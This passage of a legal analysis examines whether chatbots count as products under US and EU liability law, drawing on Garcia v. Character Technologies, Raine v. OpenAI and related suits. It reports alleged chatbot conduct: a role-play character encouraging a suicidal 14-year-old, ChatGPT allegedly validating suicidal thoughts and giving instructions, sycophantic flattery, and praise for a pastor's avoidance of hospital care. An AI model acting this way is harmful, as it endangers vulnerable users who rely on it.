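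Sneed's main reason was that strict liability might stop people from sharing ideas. He found that much more disturbing than its discouraging some inventions, which he thought society could tolerate. The foragers proposed limiting liability to books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but Sneed replied that nobody could draw such a line reliably.

The plaintiffs' better argument was that several courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products. Judge Sneed compared a chart to a compass, and added that software which "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also count as a product. He thought the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. This distinction is not very convincing, since a pilot using a chart that omits a mountain and a forager using a guide that misdescribes a mushroom are both relying on a printed description of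 nature.

Both sides in a chatbot case can use the comparison. An app that analyzes a photograph of a mushroom and labels it "edible" is like a compass, because it reads the user's situation and gives a result to act on. A chatbot that writes an essay about mushrooms is more like the guide. Sneed also held that publishers have no duty to check their authors' facts. That reasoning fits AI providers less well, because the guide had two authors, while a chatbot's answer may have no author except the model.

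In a more recent case involving software, *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that a formula for assessing defendants was not a product. Rodgers's son was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released days earlier to await trial. The state's release system used the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates whether a defendant will flee or endanger the community, and Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for it. Judge Krause wrote that under the Restatement, a product is tangible property distributed commercially, or something like electricity that people distribute and use in a similar way. The formula did not qualify because nobody distributed it commercially and because it supplied information and recommendations, which are not products. Krause also saw serious First Amendment problems in strict liability for ideas.

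The first reason would not help a company that sells subscriptions. AI companies can cite the second, because a risk score is a computed output about one person and so resembles a chatbot's answer more than a book does. The case is still weak support, because the opinion is not binding precedent and Rodgers barely argued about the definition of a product.

### What Megan Garcia alleged

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Conway assumed that the facts alleged in Garcia's complaint were true. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers who helped develop LaMDA, an early chatbot model. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA, citing the company's safety and fairness policies, and some employees worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The two men left that November and founded Character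 Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk with artificial characters, including imitations of celebrities and fictional people. The characters stutter, say "Uhm" and display dots as if someone were typing, and many insist that they are real. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mainly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 they confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and promised the character Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character wrote, "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." When he asked what would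 happen if he came right then, it replied, "please do my sweet king". He killed himself moments later.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She later agreed to drop Alphabet from the suit. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive business practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

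### A product "so far as" the design caused the harm

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's position that product law does not apply to "intangible content and ideas". Florida has no fixed definition of a product. Its Supreme Court considers the purpose of strict liability and other states' decisions before extending the doctrine to something new.

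Conway found that courts were split over whether social media and other virtual platforms are products. She followed a Florida trial court that had treated Lyft's app as a product in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). The plaintiff in that case was hit by a driver and blamed the app for distracting the driver. She also cited a recommendation from a suit against the dating app Grindr that treated Grindr's decision not to check ages as a design choice. The judge never adopted the recommendation, because the parties ended the case first.

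Conway then separated Garcia's complaints about content, which were the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. The conversations may have harmed Sewell, she wrote, but they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

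If other courts took that last step literally, they would classify too much as a product. A teenager can read a harmful passage in a novel only because the bookshop did not ask his age, but that does not make the passage a product. The Lyft case also gives limited support, because a screen can distract a driver whatever words it displays.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman rejects the distinction. He argues that designing an app is a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does.

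### One sentence, two descriptions

A product claim over the character's sentence "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love" depends heavily on whether the sentence is described as expression or as design. It is a line of dialogue in a fantasy story, and if a grieving reader had found it in a novel and taken it as an invitation to die, a product claim would fail under *Winter*. But it is also the output of an app that had admitted a 14-year-old, told him that its characters were people, and kept a character in its role even after he had talked about suicide.

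If the complaint is accurate, the chatbot's words and the lack of an age check were both causes, since changing either might have saved him. Asking which was the real cause therefore doesn't settle which description is right.

A more useful question is what the company would have had to change. An age check, a limit on hours or a button for reporting problems would work the same way whatever the characters wrote. A filter for indecent material and a feature that stops the role-play when a user mentions suicide both have to interpret the conversation. Conway treated the missing filter as a matter of design, so her category already includes some control over content. A court could draw a firmer line by restricting product claims to features that work regardless of what the words mean, but that would exclude the suicide safeguard, which seems the most relevant to Sewell's death.

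One reason to treat that safeguard differently from a demand to edit a novel is that Character.AI wrote the sentence for Sewell, in response to his messages, while a novelist writes one text for everyone and cannot know who is reading it. Character.AI's design also determined how it used what he had already written. A claim that the software failed to act on a warning from its user is therefore fairly close to a claim that a compass is defective.

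The customer in the insulin example would have more trouble, because the defect she alleges is a false sentence about a recall. She could argue that the lack of a recall check was a design choice, but the mushroom foragers could have made the same argument about a publisher that had no fact-checker.

### Google, the founders and the other claims

Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially helped integrate the component into a product and the integration made that product defective. Merely using technology like LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not have been enough. But Conway let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing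 and chips.

Goldman fears that this would make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for what a deployer does with it. Suppliers could argue that they were less involved than Google, because the order stressed how closely Google had worked with Character Technologies. That argument helps less if the model itself is defective, and Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's humanlike manner. A provider that trains a model to sound human and licenses it to a toy maker could face the same allegation.

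Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge. Conway thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could support an inference that it knew Character.AI was defective. Goldman objects that the warnings dated from before Character Technologies existed, and that either company might have fixed the problems since, but Conway could not consider such evidence on a motion to dismiss. She distinguished *Taamneh*, where Twitter had offered terrorists the same service as everyone else, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

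The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for it were missing, but said the founders controlled the company so completely that the court should treat them as one. Conway denied the founders' motions for now and gave Garcia 90 days to collect evidence on this point. The order therefore did not decide whether engineers can be personally liable for a model they designed.

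The negligence claim did not depend on whether the app was a product. Florida law normally imposes a duty to prevent another person's suicide only on defendants who have custody of that person, as a hospital does. Character Technologies never had custody of Sewell, but Conway relied on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. Garcia's claim over missing warnings also survived, because she alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. The claims over deceptive practices and unjust enrichment survived too, as did one based on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16.

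Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida typically requires offensive physical contact for this claim, and the conduct had to be directed at Garcia or happen in her presence. She learned about the conversations only after her son died.

### Is the output speech?

Character Technologies' main defense was the First Amendment. Courts had dismissed earlier suits that blamed music, films and video games for deaths, and the company argued that the First Amendment similarly protected its users' right to receive its characters' messages.

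Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men the seller could not serve. This part of the order helps providers because they can defend an output without claiming to have said it. Goldman suggests the defendants may have chosen the argument for that reason, since a company that calls itself the speaker in one case will find it harder to deny being the publisher in a defamation case.

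But Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected as speech in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). She wanted to know how the two were alike, and thought the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

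Conway did not hold that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment. The company could have raised the defense again at summary judgment, with evidence about how it trained the model. Even if it had persuaded her that the output was speech, she would still have had to decide which of Garcia's claims the Constitution barred. She also did not find that the app was defective. In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by lawyers for Garcia, the Tech Justice Law Project overstates the ruling by saying that Conway reached the core issue of whether the language model is a defective product.

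The judge's critics think the question was easy. Goldman writes that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that she could reasonably have asked only who was speaking. In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), Clay Calvert argues that chatbot characters communicate ideas through dialogue, as the games in *Brown* did. He adds that Barrett was discussing decisions about other people's posts, and that a company's editorial choices don't matter when the right belongs to the users. The free speech group FIRE compares AI output with expression that people create using any other tool. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* reports that the group filed a brief supporting the company's request for an immediate appeal, so that the ruling would not stand for years without review. The court refused that request on 15 July 2025, according to McWaters and Stubblefield's *AI-Based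 Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026).

Garcia's lawyers had replied that speech requires someone who intends to express something. Conway observed that this requirement comes from cases about conduct, such as flag burning, although she agreed that speech must be expressive. The listeners' right is also a difficulty for Garcia's side, because in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without asking whether the foreign senders had any rights. Still, people had written that mail and meant something by it, so *Lamont* does not establish a right to receive text that nobody intended. FIRE's comparison with tools is similarly limited, since it fits a politician who uses a chatbot to draft a speech better than it fits a character that composes its own messages to a child.

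The critics are probably right that the output is speech. If it were not, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize the governor, and their users would have no First Amendment objection. But treating the output as speech would not end every case like Garcia's, since defamation and fraud law also punish speech. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects First Amendment protection to defeat most injury claims, including those for negligence, unless the plaintiff meets the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. His prediction is stronger for claims about what a character said than for a claim that the company should have checked a boy's age. Goldman wrote in 2025 that the First Amendment prohibits mandatory age checks online "until we hear otherwise". In June of that year, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld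 a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites. That decision helps plaintiffs who complain about chatbots' sexual conversations with children, but it does not settle whether a state can require age checks for ordinary conversations.

### The settlement and the cases that followed

On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. ABC17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement came before any ruling on the evidence and avoided an appeal that might have set a binding precedent.

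The largest group of later cases is against OpenAI. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, the National Law Review reports. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The suits listed in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) include one by the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16. Coordination only puts the cases before one judge, so McWaters and Stubblefield read too much into the proceeding's title when they treat it as a further sign that courts accept product claims against AI companies. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, from late 2026, reports that the families are still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

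Courts in California have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In October 2023 a state court ruled that they were not, but let negligence claims go ahead. The same year a federal court in the state allowed product claims because it thought the alleged defects in the platforms' functions were comparable to defects in tangible goods. Defendants can also cite an Illinois case, *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which the plaintiffs said the gaming platform Roblox was addictive. The court rejected the claims on First Amendment grounds and treated "addictive" as another word for engaging. Goldman criticizes Conway for not discussing that decision.

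A plaintiff who fails to prove that a chatbot is a product can still win by proving negligence. In March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in the design and operation of their platforms. Internal warnings like those Garcia attributed to Google may be enough to show carelessness.

Another federal court in Florida may have to decide how far to follow Conway. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Conway's broad view of duty would help the plaintiff.

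### The European answer

The European Union has settled part of the question by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines "product" to include software, and its preamble mentions AI systems. Software counts whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, so a company could not avoid the directive by calling its chatbot an online service. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

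The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Companies update chatbots constantly, so parties in early cases may dispute whether an updated model is a new product. Member states have until the same date to write the new directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges should interpret existing national law to match it as far as they can.

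Even so, Europe has kept a version of Sneed's distinction. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive's preamble likewise states that information is not a product, and it excludes the content of digital files such as e-books.

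A chatbot's answer is information that software generates, so both halves of that rule apply to it. In a European court, Garcia would not have had to argue that Character.AI was a product and could have gone straight to whether it was unsafe. The insulin customer could also sue for her injuries there. The provider would answer that its software had worked normally and only the information was wrong. She would then have to persuade the court that software which invents a recall is not working normally.

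## What makes a chatbot defective

A court that accepts a chatbot as a product must still decide whether it was defective. This is harder to judge than a cracked rung on a ladder, because the same software may answer a desperate message well one night and badly the next. Most of the suits that raise this problem are against OpenAI. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025.

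### The Raines' allegations and OpenAI's answer

Adam started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had been using GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. His parents' lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), allege that the model made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions.

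The family blames OpenAI's design of the product. In a petition filed in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, the plaintiffs in seven similar cases later listed the features at issue in all eight cases: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, constant availability, pressure to keep the conversation going, and "heightened sycophancy", meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them.

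The Raines also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended the conversation. They claim that OpenAI put engagement ahead of Adam's safety, according to Fortune (2025). They want OpenAI to verify ages, give parents control over children's accounts, and end any conversation about methods of suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

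In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. According to TIME, the company's July 2022 guidelines for the model's behavior called for a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", when a user raised self-harm. The May 2024 guidelines instead told the model not to "change or quit the conversation", while forbidding it to encourage self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) describes a further revision, two months before Adam died, that allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from a list of disallowed content.

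In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had misused the service. It also said that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT (Carrier Management (2025)), which is mainly an argument about causation.

Most of the family's claims don't require proof that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them, although TIME writes that their lawyers must prove this. Such proof would matter for punitive damages. The *First Amended Complaint* begins with strict liability for defective design and inadequate warnings, then repeats both accusations as negligence claims.

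### What an ordinary user expects

California lets a plaintiff prove a design defect in either of two ways, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). One is the consumer-expectation test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raines rely on this test. The test suits a system with varying outputs because the jury does not need to know why the model produced a particular reply.

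In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), however, the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Jurors already know that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but they need an engineer's help to judge how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision.

The allegation that a homework helper gave a child instructions for suicide is close to the exploding car, because most parents would expect that never to happen, however the software works. The allegation that the model's warmth made Adam dependent is more like the wheel assembly, because people have no settled expectation of how friendly a chatbot should be over seven months. A judge could therefore allow the test for the allegation about instructions but not for the one about warmth.

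The test would help the insulin customer less. Chatbots are well known for factual mistakes, so a provider such as OpenAI could argue that an ordinary user expects some.

### Comparing the design with a safer one

California's other test, usually called risk-utility, weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The Restatement requires a safer alternative design, but California treats that as only one factor among several. Under *Barker*, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A family suing in a state that follows the Restatement more closely would have a harder task than the Raines.

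OpenAI had already built part of the alternative design the Raines propose. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company uses its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. This is good evidence that blocking was technically possible, but weaker evidence that it was wise. Someone who can't get song lyrics loses very little, while a suicidal person may be in more danger if their only confidant suddenly refuses to talk.

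For the same reason, the 2024 instruction to stay in the conversation may not have made ChatGPT less safe. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI relaxed the rule to "prioritize engagement", but a company advised by psychiatrists might have made the same change. Experts will have to say which response protects more people. The Raines have a stronger argument where they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam, because the 2024 guidelines prohibited that too, and a written rule doesn't protect users if the model doesn't follow it.

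### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

Negligence concerns the company's conduct rather than the product. The Raines allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". This could show carelessness, but not a defect, because a rushed model may still be safe.

Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if

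B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. B includes any usefulness that the product loses, as well as money.

Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users, and its provider is considering software that detects users in crisis. One version ends the conversation, while a gentler one shows a helpline and lets the chatbot continue under stricter rules. Each version mistakenly reacts to 5 million harmless conversations a year, such as a novelist's questions about a character. All figures here are invented, including the $10 million for L, the value placed on one life.

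| Yearly figures (invented) | End the conversation | Show a helpline and continue |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $40 million | $20 million |
| Cost of false alarms | 5 million × $15 = $75 million | 5 million × $1 = $5 million |
| Total burden | $115 million | $25 million |
| Deaths prevented | 10 | 6 |
| Value of harm prevented | $100 million | $60 million |
| B per user | $2.30 | $0.50 |
| P × L per user | 1 in 5 million × $10 million = $2.00 | 6 in 50 million × $10 million = $1.20 |

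On these numbers, leaving out the helpline version would be negligent, because its burden of 50 cents is less than the $1.20 of harm it would prevent. Leaving out the stricter version would not be negligent, because its burden of $2.30 is more than the $2.00 of harm it would prevent. But the result is sensitive to the estimates. If a wrongly ended conversation cost the user $10 instead of $15, the burden of the stricter version would fall to $90 million, which is less than the harm it would prevent. Even then, the helpline version would be the better choice, because the stricter one would cost $65 million more and prevent only $40 million more harm.

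The size of the service also matters. The risk to any one user is tiny, but a provider with 50 million users can predict several deaths a year and spread the cost of preventing them across its users. A company with 50,000 users and the same risk per person would prevent about $60,000 of harm a year, so it could not reasonably spend $20 million building the helpline version. It might still be negligent if its model's provider offered that version for $10,000 and it did not buy it.

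Jurors do not have to do this arithmetic, and a company that shows them a dollar value for a child's life may hurt its case. But using the formula requires both sides to discuss false alarms, which the families' complaints tend to leave out and providers are likely to emphasize.

### Warnings

In California, strict liability for a missing warning covers only risks that the maker knew about or could have discovered from the best scientific knowledge available when it distributed the product. The date of each internal report or published study could therefore matter.

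Allan Brooks, another plaintiff suing OpenAI, alleges in a complaint posted by Tech Justice Law (2025) that the company distributed ChatGPT "without a single warning to consumers" that it could cause depression and psychosis. OpenAI did warn users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which helped it defeat Mark Walters's lawsuit. But a parent would not learn from that warning that long conversations might deepen a child's despair.

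A better warning would help only if it reached someone able to act on it. An adult in the middle of a delusion may not believe a notice that the chatbot encourages delusions, but a parent who reads one when a child opens an account can refuse permission. Under the Restatement, a company also generally cannot just warn people about a risk that it could reasonably design out of its product.

### Evidence of a defect

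Much of the useful evidence is in the company's files. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will request internal evaluations and the records of red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave before its release. An internal report that GPT-4o encouraged suicidal test users would help prove that the design was dangerous and that OpenAI knew it. An employee's general worry about a rushed launch would prove less, unless the employee had identified the danger that later harmed someone.

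Comparing versions may be more persuasive, because a safer earlier model is an alternative design that already exists. An expert could run the same test conversations on GPT-4o, its predecessor and its successor. It may also be possible to compare one user's conversations before and after an upgrade. Zane Shamblin's family alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). If his conversations changed after the upgrade, that would support the family's claim, though a jury would also have to consider whether his condition changed at about the same time.

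OpenAI has made changes since Adam's death. On the day his parents sued, it published a post about improving how ChatGPT blocks content and helping users reach emergency services. It acknowledged in the post that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. About a month later, it added parental controls. Courts restrict the use of such changes as evidence because companies would be slower to fix their products if every repair counted as an admission of fault.

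The restrictions on using a later fix as evidence depend on the court. In federal cases, Rule 407 bars plaintiffs from using one to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, but they may use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. California's state courts also exclude later fixes as proof of negligence, but *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) allows them as evidence in strict liability cases. The Raines could therefore show a jury the parental controls as evidence of a defect, while a family suing in federal court probably could not. Neither rule clearly excludes the acknowledgment about long conversations, because it is a statement rather than a repair.

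Timing can also weaken this evidence. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. The withdrawal shows how quickly the company could change the model's manner, but Adam never used that update because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died.

### A failure rate and a single conversation

Suppose a model responds dangerously in 2% of test conversations with suicidal users. The figure is invented, but plaintiffs will look for one like it. It would be useful in Hand's formula, which concerns risks across all users, but much less so for deciding whether a defect harmed one person.

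Product law usually distinguishes a design defect, which is present in every unit, from a manufacturing defect, which occurs when a unit is made incorrectly. A dangerous reply resembles a manufacturing defect because it departs from what the company intended and from what most users receive. But the same model also produced the good replies, so there is no faulty unit. The plaintiff must therefore argue that the design is defective although it works 98% of the time, and the provider will answer that no design works every time.

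Plaintiffs face a similar difficulty in proving that an alternative design would have prevented the failure. A design that reduced the failure rate from 2% to 1% would prevent half of the dangerous conversations, but nobody could say whether the conversation at issue was among them. A plaintiff has to show that prevention was more likely than not, and 50% falls just short. A design that reduced the rate to 0.5% would prevent three-quarters of the failures, which might be enough.

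Plaintiffs have a stronger case if they can identify the conditions under which the model fails. A car whose fuel tank ruptures only in rear-end collisions is defective even though most journeys end safely, because engineers can say when the danger arises. If the hypothetical 2% failure rate were 1% in short conversations and 30% after several months of messages, the plaintiff could identify a flaw in how the model handles long conversations. OpenAI's acknowledgment about long conversations helps the Raines make that argument. An expert could also replay Adam's messages to the same version of the model many times and count the dangerous replies, if OpenAI has kept that version and its settings.

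Like a failure rate, OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals does not settle whether ChatGPT was defective. It shows that ChatGPT had a safeguard that often worked, so the family cannot plausibly claim there was none. But a safeguard that worked 100 times can still be defective. The 377 flagged messages do not settle the question either, because some flags may have been false alarms and ChatGPT may have answered many of those messages well. A jury would have to read its reply to each one.

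### Dividing fault between provider and deployer

In *Raine*, OpenAI both built the model and offered the chatbot to the public. Responsibility is harder to assign when a business deploys someone else's model. American product law generally lets an injured person sue any company in the chain that sold the product, including a shop that had no part in designing it. A company that supplied only a component can also be liable, and Google remained a defendant in Megan Garcia's case under that rule.

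Suppose a tutoring company licenses a model, gives it the name and personality of a friendly older student, instructs it to keep children talking, and switches off the provider's crisis filter. If a child is harmed, the company is probably mostly at fault. The provider would be more exposed to liability if it had let customers switch off the filter without asking what they were building. If the company had instead left every safeguard on and the provider had then replaced the model overnight with a worse one, the provider would bear most of the fault.

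The division also determines who pays. California makes each negligent defendant liable for all of the plaintiff's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of non-economic losses, such as grief. Suppose a jury awarded $2 million for economic losses and $8 million for non-economic losses, and put 30% of the fault on the provider. If the tutoring company were bankrupt, the provider could owe $4.4 million. Under strict liability it could owe the full $10 million, because California courts have refused to divide non-economic losses among companies that are strictly liable for selling the same defective product. The provider's contract could require the tutoring company to repay it, but the provider would recover little from a bankrupt company.

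In California, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, is suing Microsoft as well as OpenAI, although Microsoft neither built GPT-4o nor ran ChatGPT. Edelson PC calls the suit the first wrongful-death case over a chatbot to name Microsoft. The complaint accuses Microsoft of approving GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. If that is true, it is a reasonable basis for a negligence claim but a weaker one for strict liability, unless Microsoft also helped sell ChatGPT.

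### The California suits against OpenAI

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve suits, including *Raine* and the Adams case, be coordinated. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the Adams estate, opposed it. The order stayed all twelve suits until a judge was assigned to manage them, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. The order was a setback for the Raines, who had sued more than two months before most of the others.

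The group had grown to about two dozen suits by a hearing on 24 July 2026, when plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By 1 December, 33 were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

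Four more plaintiffs sued in San Francisco on 14 October 2026: James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill, and the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Works and Hill developed psychosis and are recovering. Mathias had no history of mental illness, and his family alleges that ChatGPT steered him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. He died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine and several months after OpenAI introduced its new safeguards. His case could test whether those safeguards were adequate, although the coordinated suits have so far concentrated on GPT-4o.

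Other California cases concern medical advice. In one, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to stop taking the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In another, a Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay treatment until he suffered a pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The alleged defect in these cases is closer to bad information, so *Winter*, the mushroom guide case, is a greater obstacle for these plaintiffs than for the Raines.

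The 33 suits do not include those in federal court. In one of the federal suits, the estate of Suzanne Adams's son is suing over his suicide. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that on 13 April 2026 Judge Seeborg, who had decided *Bouck*, refused to pause that case for the state proceedings. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven more federal suits that month.

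Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in their own states' courts on 14 October, following Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They may not have to prove a design defect to win on that claim, but the documents they obtain could help the families who do have to prove one.

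California judges have made few rulings on these questions. On the day of Seeborg's ruling, a San Francisco judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). That emergency order did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. As of early December 2026, public reports showed no trial date in *Raine* and no ruling on duty, defect or causation. California's coordinated suits against social media companies are a rough guide to how long such cases may take. The Los Angeles Superior Court ruled on the complaints in October 2023 (*Social Media Cases* (2023)), and the first jury verdict came almost two and a half years later.

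## Did the output cause the harm?

A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot was defective, or that its provider was careless, must still show that the fault caused the injury. Judges have rarely ruled on causation in AI cases, partly because it is usually a question for the jury. Defendants prefer to argue that they owed no duty, which a judge can decide before trial.

The customer in the insulin example can probably show factual cause, since she would not have thrown away her vials without the false recall. A defendant's conduct does not have to be the only cause. Some complaints call an output a "substantial factor" in the harm, but in California conduct is normally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The phrase matters mostly when each of two causes would have been enough alone, as when two fires merge and burn down a house.

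Proximate cause narrows liability further. Suppose a taxi hits the customer on her way to buy new insulin and breaks her leg. She was on that street because of the false recall, but a traffic accident is not the kind of danger that makes a false recall notice wrongful, so the provider would not be liable for the injury. If a pharmacist deliberately poisoned her, the crime would probably be a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability. But a later act usually doesn't relieve the defendant of liability if the defendant should have guarded against that act, and most plaintiffs suing over chatbots depend on this exception.

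### Following wrong medical advice

The causal chain is shortest when a user does what a chatbot recommends. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor suing OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism, alleges that he followed ChatGPT's advice for five weeks. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a dizzy spell forced him to stop mid-sermon on 8 June 2025. Medics examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT then gave him a recovery plan that kept him mostly in a recliner. Hours before he called 911 on 13 July, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT answered that it was "not something dangerous". The hospital found massive clots in both lungs.

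Winters's decision to stay at home is unlikely to count as a superseding cause, since ChatGPT had recommended it. Factual cause is harder to prove. Winters can argue that weeks in the recliner produced the clots, and his doctors blamed his lack of mobility. But he was often too dizzy to walk, so he might have spent much of June in the recliner anyway. He can also argue that ChatGPT kept him away from a hospital that would have found the clots in time. His doctors thought that a series of smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If they were right, he was ill before ChatGPT recommended the recliner. That would weaken the argument about immobility but strengthen the one about the hospital, because a scan in June might have found those clots. OpenAI could reply that medics saw him in June and were not alarmed, and that doctors had been dismissing his symptoms for years.

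Winters's messages help both sides. In June he wrote, "The people in my church think I'm crazy for not going to the hospital", and ChatGPT praised his choice as "incredibly brave". Other people had given him the right advice and he had rejected it, but ChatGPT had offered him reasons to reject it. A jury could find both sides at fault. California reduces a plaintiff's damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault, so if the jury assigned 40% to Winters, he would recover 60% of his losses.

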